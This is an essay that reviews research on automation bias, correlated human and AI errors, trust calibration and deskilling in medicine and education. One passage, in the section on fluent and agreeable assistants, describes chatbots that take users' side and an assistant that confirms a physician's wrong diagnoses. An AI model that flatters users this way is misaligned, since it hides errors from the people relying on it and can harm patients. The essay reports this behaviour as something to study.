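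Laboratory studies of older automation rarely had to consider whether an aid's errors would coincide with its users' weaknesses. In the Berlin experiment, the researchers chose which fault the aid would misdiagnose, so its error had no built-in tendency to occur where students were weak. An AI trained on physicians' diagnoses may learn to repeat their mistakes, and any AI that reads the same blurred scan as a physician lacks the same information.

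Recent measurements suggest that the overlap between human and model errors can be large. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared language models with people on questions about AI safety, taking the most common answer of three people as the human judgement. People were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items, compared with the roughly 22 percent expected if their errors had been unrelated. People could therefore have corrected a little over a third of Sonnet's errors, instead of almost two thirds.

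Human and model errors had a correlation of .41, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they fall on exactly the same items. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of .60. The table applies these correlations to the illustration, where the reviewer still errs on 150 of the 1,000 cases.

| Relation between the errors | Correlation | AI errors that the reviewer also makes, out of 100 |
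|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 15 |
| Overlapping, as in the illustration | .33 | 50 |
| As between people and a model | .41 | 59 |
| As between two models | .60 | 79 |

The correlations come from questions about AI safety, so the values will probably differ in medicine. But their ranking matters to a hospital considering a second AI to check the first. At equal accuracy, a physician would catch 41 of the first AI's errors, while the second AI would catch 21.

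Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of .77 between their errors. The researchers put the usual correlation between human forecasters at .1 to .3. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not reduce the figure for the models. Some of the correlation is natural in forecasting, because an event that nobody expects makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also no longer a current model. Still, agreement among the three models would give a user much less reassurance than it seems to offer.

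It would help if users could tell a model to think differently from them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this with language models on two sets of forecasting questions. The models' errors correlated strongly with people's on one set and more modestly on the other. The researchers then prompted the models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human reasoning or their own, or to rely on different information. Except with contrarian reasoning on one set, the errors remained positively correlated, and the gains were small.

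Overlap is not inevitable, however. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares language models specially trained for the task with the majority vote of a panel of 48 experts, using 89 research pitches in management.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

If the experts' and models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 19 pitches. Both were wrong on 20, so their errors were practically unrelated. But the experts were right on only 37 of the 89 pitches. If they had always overridden the models, they would have corrected 13 of the models' 33 errors and replaced 32 right answers with wrong ones. People can benefit from unrelated errors only if they know when they, rather than the models, are right.

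Evidence that a person shares with an AI can mislead her even when it doesn't lead them both to the same error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's judgement as independent, although it rests partly on information she already has, and so counts that information twice. If the overlap is small, she still benefits from the AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse than they would be without its advice. Only a sufficiently capable AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting.

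Suppose a physician initially considers an infection and a drug reaction equally likely. A shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely with an infection, and the patient's history is six times as likely with a drug reaction. The odds of an infection are then 4 to 6, or 40 percent, so she rightly favours the drug reaction. A program that uses only the X-ray then gives odds of 4 to 1 for an infection. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets odds of 16 to 6, or 73 percent. The program's reading of the X-ray is correct but adds no new information, and she now favours the less likely diagnosis. To avoid counting the X-ray twice, she needs to know which evidence the program used, which a confidence score does not show.

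## How trust and expertise change the expected effects

A physician's trust in an aid affects the routine-failure trade-off because it determines how reliable she believes the aid is, and so whether she thinks checking is worth the effort. With the values used earlier for the effort of a check, she will think it worthwhile unless she believes the aid is right more than about 94 percent of the time. If the aid is actually right 90 percent of the time, it makes ten errors in 100 cases. She checks and misses two of them if she believes it is right 92 percent of the time, but stops checking and misses all ten if she believes it is right 95 percent of the time.

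In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A physician with a full waiting room may rely on a program she distrusts. She may also trust a program but decide without it because her hospital requires her to. Her trust is calibrated if it matches what the program can do. It also has to be specific to the task, since a language model's good record at summarising charts is a poor reason to trust it with doses.

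### The expectation of perfect automation

Human factors researchers long expected people to trust machines highly at first but lose that trust easily. They reasoned that people know other people make mistakes but assume machines work almost perfectly, so an obvious error would lower trust in a machine more than trust in a person. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested this account in 2002. If it applied to AI, people would check an aid too little until its first visible error and use it too little afterwards.

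Researchers in Berlin tested this in three online experiments, published in 2022, with 823 participants in the final samples. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at a fictional chemical plant. Each made ten decisions with advice that supposedly came from an AI, a conventional decision support program or an experienced colleague. The researchers described all three advisers as more than 90 percent reliable. Half of the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation, such as a full loan for an unemployed applicant with large debts. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100.

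| Task | Colleague | AI | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the colleague most in every task, and the error did not reduce their trust in machines more than their trust in the colleague. In the loan task, the error lowered trust by about four points, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .053). Participants also underestimated how reliable their advisers were. On average, they rated the advice as 75 to 85 percent reliable, depending on the task, although at least nine of the ten recommendations had been right.

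These results are evidence against the idea that people expect automation to be perfect, but they don't show that people are too cautious with AI. The researchers excluded 77 people, about one in six of those who received an obviously wrong recommendation, for following it exactly. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the recommendation too much or hadn't paid attention. The colleague was also an expert, unlike the human advisers in earlier studies, which may explain why people trusted the colleague more.

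The loan experiment shows why Lee and See's distinction matters. Participants reported more trust in the colleague but followed the colleague's advice no more closely than a machine's. When asked who should assess their own loan application, however, they preferred a machine. Low reported trust in AI is therefore weak evidence that people will check its answers.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

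*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of over-reliance. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning. Their participants answered questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

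In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat for a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 93 percent of the time and wrong ones 80 percent.

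The 80 percent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. People who were unsure may also have been more likely to open the chat. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and in that comparison access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

Relying on this chatbot was reasonable on average. It was right for about half of the questions, so people with access to it got about 51 percent right overall, compared with 46 percent for those without. If *r* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, people do better with it when

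71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) > 45.8

This holds whenever *r* is above 36 percent, assuming that people would behave the same way with a better or worse chatbot. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. Worryingly, people did not seem to know when they had been misled. Those with the chatbot were 77 percent confident in their answers, compared with 65 percent for those without it, and chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

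People who reported more trust in AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. This is consistent with trust discouraging checking. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

### Physicians with wrong advice

Results from puzzles are a poor guide to medicine, where people have professional knowledge and know that errors can harm patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put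 errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure is an average over six patients, only three of whom had wrong advice. If the errors didn't affect the other three diagnoses, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each patient with wrong advice. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

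The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals made that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

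Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that supported consultations. The researchers could not tell better than chance whether a physician's notes came from a consultation with PreA or without it, and they found no significant differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatments. This suggests that physicians had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what physicians would have written anyway, so the comparison does not show what physicians do when an assessment is wrong.

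### Discounting right advice

Other professionals rely on AI too little. In the experiment with more than 225 radiologists, AI advice made no average difference to accuracy. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and the other economists who ran it compared the radiologists' judgements with what Bayes' rule implies, and concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information.

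Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then supplies new evidence that is 16 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The odds should rise to 16 to 4, or a chance of 80 percent. If she treats the evidence as only four times as likely, she ends at 4 to 4, or 50 percent, and may miss a case that her estimate and the AI's evidence together were enough to find.

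The economists also found that the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. This error makes people give the AI too much weight, so it partly offsets the radiologists' tendency to give it too little. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct that tendency but worsen the error of ignoring the overlap.

Physicians with a chatbot can also leave much of its ability unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed fictitious patients with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have distrusted the model, but they also had to write their own prompts, and some may not have known how to get a good answer.

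The trials in Pakistan and the United States therefore do not contradict each other. Physicians in the Pakistani trial were given recommendations to accept or reject, while those in the US trial had to obtain advice before they could rely on it. The same physician could make both errors, following a prominent wrong diagnosis in one case and failing to ask a useful question in another.

### Whether expertise protects

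Defenders of the trade-off saw no sign that expertise changes it, but critics doubt that results from students apply to skilled people. Vaccaro and colleagues think skill helps people tell when to trust the AI.

An older mammography experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, is still one of the best tests because it separated radiologists by experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures show the share of mammograms rated correctly. The last two apply those shares to an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, as in the last 40 cases, and to one that is right 99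 percent of the time.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, 70% reliable AI | Overall, 99% reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 80.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 81.9% |

Experience helped radiologists a lot when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced were right less than half the time in those cases. When the suggestion was right, experience changed accuracy by less than three points. With a 99 percent reliable AI, the most and least experienced groups would therefore have almost the same average accuracy. A hospital that tracked only that average might conclude that it no longer needed its most experienced radiologists, even though they would still catch more than twice as many of the AI's errors as the least experienced.

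This calculation assumes that radiologists would behave the same way with a better AI, but they might check it less. The experiment also used an unusually high error rate and a simulated system. Still, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence of the same pattern, with junior trainees and non-specialists agreeing more often with wrong AI output, and people deferring more when an answer is harder to verify.

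Expertise probably protects against bad advice in two ways. A specialist may know the right answer before she sees the advice, and she can check a doubtful answer faster and more reliably than a trainee. Neither helps much outside her own field, where a language model will still readily answer. A cardiologist who asks about a rash may be no better than a trainee at judging the reply.

Favouring one's own judgement can also look like protection, because it leads people to reject wrong advice. Evidence that expertise itself helps would have to show that experts reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. The mammography results are consistent with this, since the very experienced radiologists did best with both right and wrong suggestions. The 2023 analysis of the other radiologists suggests that professionals do not always reject advice this selectively.

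Training in AI did not make the physicians in the Pakistan trial safe from wrong advice. They had taken a 20-hour course that covered how language models fail, and the model's errors still lowered their scores. Every physician took the course, so the trial does not show how an untrained group would have done.

### What fluent and agreeable assistants add

A language model's wording alone can change how much people trust it. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using a simulated AI search engine. When its responses contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered the questions more accurately.

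Less is known about how much fluent writing adds to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. A direct test would compare how people respond to the same wrong diagnosis when it is given as a bare label and as a well-written paragraph. The trial in Pakistan made no such comparison, so its results cannot be attributed to the chatbot's prose.

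People trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, which has little to do with its accuracy. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots that either tended to take their side or did not. People whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced that they were right, rated its answers as better, and trusted it more.

An agreeable assistant could remove the disagreement that would have made a physician reconsider a diagnosis. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the program was right and the physician wrong about 18. If she tells an assistant her diagnosis first, and it agrees with her instead of giving the correct diagnosis for nine of those patients, she loses half of the possible corrections and sees nine of her mistakes apparently confirmed. The older experiments offer little guidance here because their aids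 gave the same advice whatever the user thought.

### What reduces over-reliance

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. Participants in this group who opened the chat rejected 42.3 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among those without pay and feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical.

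| Share of questions answered correctly | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But pay and feedback also made people much better without the chatbot. Compared with working without it, access to its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points among people who got pay and feedback and 12 among those who didn't, so the harm did not shrink. The experiment also introduced pay and feedback together, and most of the effect may have come from the feedback, which physicians rarely get so quickly.

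Warning people about particular answers may be more practical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six fictitious patients. Three recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

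This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much the cues would help in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. Language models' natural errors often overlap, and the light would tend to stay green for an error that all the models make. Physicians who have learned to double-check only when the light is red might then check such an answer less than they would without the light.

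A general warning takes fewer resources and needs no second model. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people, mostly students, a dashboard that ranked job applicants and had them select five of ten. For each of two jobs, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Before starting, one group read that the system could make errors. A second group read that its members were responsible for the decision and legally obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment. A third received only general information.

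For the first job, people who had read about errors opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with eight in the group given general information. This is modest evidence that the warning increased checking, because the groups did not differ significantly on the other eight measures of checking for that job. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, though people who read it reported feeling more responsible. People who checked more also chose better applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both.

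### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine. *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and monitor their operation. Under the same qualifier, overseers must be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

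These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need to comply were late. The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

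Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is the right target and ask whether the law should instead regulate the risk of automation bias itself. They argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. A physician whose hospital gives her two minutes per patient can be fully aware of automation bias and still be unable to do anything about it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both the provider and the organisation using the system be accountable.

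The experiments support their doubts. The group that Kupfer and colleagues reminded of its legal duty felt more responsible but did not check significantly more, and wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had learned to evaluate AI output critically. There is better evidence for telling users where a particular system fails than for giving them a general reminder to be careful. A provider could do this under the duty to explain the system's limitations, for example by telling radiologists which kinds of tumour the program most often misses.

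## What happens when the aid is taken away

Experiments on return-to-manual performance usually remove the automation after minutes or hours of use. A hospital might use a diagnostic program for years before an outage, and by then some of its physicians may never have worked without it. The outage could expose three different losses.

| Loss | Example during an outage | How long it takes to develop | What repairs it |
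|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the current situation | A physician does not know which drugs her patients are taking | Minutes or hours | Reading the charts |
| Decay of a skill | A radiologist who used to find small tumours now overlooks some | Weeks to years | Practice |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A radiologist who trained with the program never learned to find them | The whole of training | Learning the skill from the beginning |

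In a few of the older experiments, people may have failed to learn the task while they had the aid. For example, participants in the ship experiment by Patton and colleagues had learned little about the task by the time they lost the aid.

Researchers need a different test for each loss. They can detect decay by comparing people's performance with their own earlier performance. People who learned with an aid have no earlier skill to compare, so researchers have to compare them with others who learned without it.

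### Losing a skill without noticing

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI could damage skills more than older automation did. Skills fade when people stop using them, and mental skills fade more than physical ones. AI takes over more of the thinking than an autopilot does, so its users should lose more skill.

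Stephen Casner and colleagues studied airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering what came next and recognising failed instruments.

Macnamara and colleagues also think that people may not notice that their skills have declined. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI every day is still doing her job and getting good results, so she has little reason to suspect that she has become worse at finding tumours herself, whereas a surgeon who stops operating knows that she is out of practice. A trainee who gets most scans right with an AI may likewise believe that she has learned to read them.

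Macnamara and colleagues' argument was theoretical. They presented no data of their own and knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The weakest step is the assumption that using an aid means not practising the skill. If a program marks a suspicious spot, the radiologist still practises judging whether it is a tumour. The program may also mark spots she would have missed, which gives her feedback she would rarely get otherwise. An aid could therefore weaken a skill or teach it, and the only way to find out is to test people without the aid.

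### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can draw a green box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. A common measure of doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

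Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at examinations from four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. After its introduction, the program was on some days and off others. The main comparison is between patients examined without AI in the three months before the introduction and patients examined without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

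| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell at all four centres, and by 6.0 percentage points overall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before.

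The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison centres without AI over the same months. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent searching. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The largest falls also came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

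The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. The rate across all 1,382 later examinations was 24.0 percent. If lost skill explains the whole change, introducing AI made detection worse overall. That would be surprising, since 20 randomised trials had found an average gain of about eight percentage points from AI. A change in the patients would explain why the later rates were lower both with and without AI.

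Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may be misleading. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and not for others, their unaided work may be worse than it was before the trial. AI would then look helpful even if its only effect was to make their unaided work worse. The Polish figures fit this explanation and a change in patients equally well.

The lower rate may have mattered less to patients than it seems. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per unaided examination after the introduction (0.063) as before it (0.062). Advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

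### Lost skill or changed habits

Skill decay is an odd explanation for the Polish result. The doctors had decades of practice and still performed almost half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice after three months of using it.

*Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a different explanation from Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers. He speculated that the doctors had become used to looking for the green box and lacked a cue when it was gone. The team had not expected a fall in performance and collected no data on its cause. Bowden and colleagues suspected something similar in their air traffic experiment, where people seemed to rely on highlighting to direct their attention.

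In a published reply to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI. If doctors keep looking this way when they work without AI, they may find fewer growths even though they can still recognise them. They could perhaps recover quickly once they noticed the habit, whereas a radiologist who had forgotten what small tumours look like would need to relearn it.

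In another reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute that the change is necessarily a loss and call it skill reallocation. If AI reliably watches for growths, doctors can pay more attention to showing the whole bowel lining to the camera and deciding which growths matter. That would be a sensible division of work, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors got better at those tasks. In their response to the letters, they described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

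### Results that disagree

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The table gives the share in which they found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

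| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI was taken away differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. This is evidence against a very large loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland.

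The effect on the less experienced doctors is harder to judge, because they kept learning. On average, their examinations in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden some damage from AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. A comparison group of trainees who never had AI would have shown how much improvement to expect without it.

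Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On this view, AI changes how doctors search only while they keep using it, which fits an explanation based on habit.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. Over three years, 53 doctors examined patients both with and without it, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors whose detection rates had been at least 25 percent before the program arrived, and showed no significant change among those with lower rates. These doctors had continuing exposure to AI, as the Polish doctors did,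 but apparently without any loss in detection.

Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura responds to critics of the Japanese study and concedes that research on this kind of deskilling has varied too much in duration, participants and method to settle the question. The Polish result is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to predict how much skill a hospital's doctors will lose.

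### People who learn with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI did better without it than three who had trained without AI. They might have been expected to do worse, because they had no earlier skill to fall back on. Training involved at least 500 supervised examinations, and the study compared each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI.

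The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5 percent of patients, compared with 7.1 percent. Orzeszko and colleagues think that these doctors learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training. The doctors did seem to take about a minute longer over each examination, though the records lacked the examination time for 38 percent of patients.

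This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 6,000 patients, because only six doctors took part and the researchers did not assign them to their training at random. Even if training made no difference, all three doctors from the AI group would outperform the other three by luck one time in 20. The result does show that doctors can train with AI and still be able to work without it.

Experiments in education and programming have found harm to learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave almost 1,000 Turkish high school students mathematics problems to practise. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. Macnamara and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which an aid raises performance while hiding a failure to learn. The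 students who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers. They had 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, complete tasks with a programming library new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one.

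Both experiments tested people soon after practice, so they show how much people learned in a short time, not what they would know after a year of work. A programmer who uses the same library every day may eventually learn it with or without an assistant. But both experiments assigned people at random, so they are better evidence about cause than any of the colonoscopy studies.

The kind of help may explain why the trainee doctors did well and the students did badly. The colonoscopy program marked possible growths, which the doctor still had to judge and remove. The chatbot could solve the whole problem, so students could copy the solution without working out any of it.

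### Whether hints leave more skill than answers

If the degree of automation matters for learning, people should keep more skill after using an aid that gives hints than after using one that gives answers. None of the four colonoscopy studies can test this, because in each one the program did the same thing for every doctor who used it. The Polish study shows a possible loss of skill with an aid that only marks places to look, so a low degree of automation may not be enough to keep experienced people from losing skill.

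Bastani and colleagues did vary the help, giving a third group of students a chatbot that offered hints designed with teachers and avoided revealing the answer. These students did 127 percent better than students without AI during practice and about the same in the exam. The hints therefore prevented the harm but did not make students more skilled than ordinary practice did.

The two chatbots differed in more than their degree of automation. The researchers had given the tutoring version the correct solutions and information about common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often made errors, so some of the harm may have come from wrong explanations. A cleaner experiment would give both chatbots the same information and change only whether they revealed the answer.

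The 12-week experiment in chess clubs came closer to this. Students who could reveal the best move before playing improved less than half as much as those who could not, though they also practised less.

How much people learn may depend more on when the aid gives them information than on how much it gives. The chess players who learned more also saw the moves they had missed, but only after trying to find them, which fits the generation effect. A diagnostic program that gives a full diagnosis after the trainee has committed to her own could teach her more than one that gives a hint before she starts thinking, even though the full diagnosis counts as a higher degree of automation.

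Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who left the work to it. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to understand the library might have learned more with any aid. The evidence for hints therefore comes mainly from the students and chess players, who were learning something for the first time. It may not apply to experienced radiologists, who would need to keep a skill they already have.

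### When the loss matters

Some skills are not worth keeping. Suppose a program diagnoses 90 patients in 100 correctly, and a physician working alone diagnoses 80 correctly. After some years with the program, she would get only 60 right on her own. If she accepts every diagnosis the program gives, this decline does not affect her patients while the program is working. If the program is down 1 percent of the time, the decline means an average of 0.2 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients over the year, while using the program adds almost ten.

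The decline does more harm if she uses her skill to correct the program. If their errors are unrelated, she would at first have correctly diagnosed eight of the ten patients it misdiagnoses, but later only six. She may also stop checking once she finds too few errors to justify the effort.

When an aid is always available, the physician no longer needs to make every diagnosis, but someone still has to recognise when the program is wrong. Diagnosing and catching the program's errors are overlapping but different skills. A radiologist who judges only the spots that a program marks may stay good at telling tumours from harmless shadows but lose the ability to find a tumour in an unmarked part of the scan.

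Macnamara and colleagues accept that manual skill may become unnecessary where AI is close to perfect in almost all circumstances. They doubt that medicine will reach that point, because new viruses and unusual injuries will keep producing cases unlike those in the training data. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on the Polish study said that one could ask whether lost skill matters if doctors find more cancer, but that a biased AI that nobody supervises could repeat the same mistakes on a massive scale.

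Hospitals might preserve skill by having doctors occasionally work without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. They also suggest auditing performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a loss that doctors had not noticed. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand. But nobody yet knows how much practice doctors would need. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

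Practising without AI also puts patients at risk. If AI really raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points, doctors working without it will miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 100 they examine. For experienced doctors, a few days without AI might be enough to show whether their skills have declined. Trainees need far more practice, but they could get much of it from recorded examinations, where missing a growth doesn't harm a patient.
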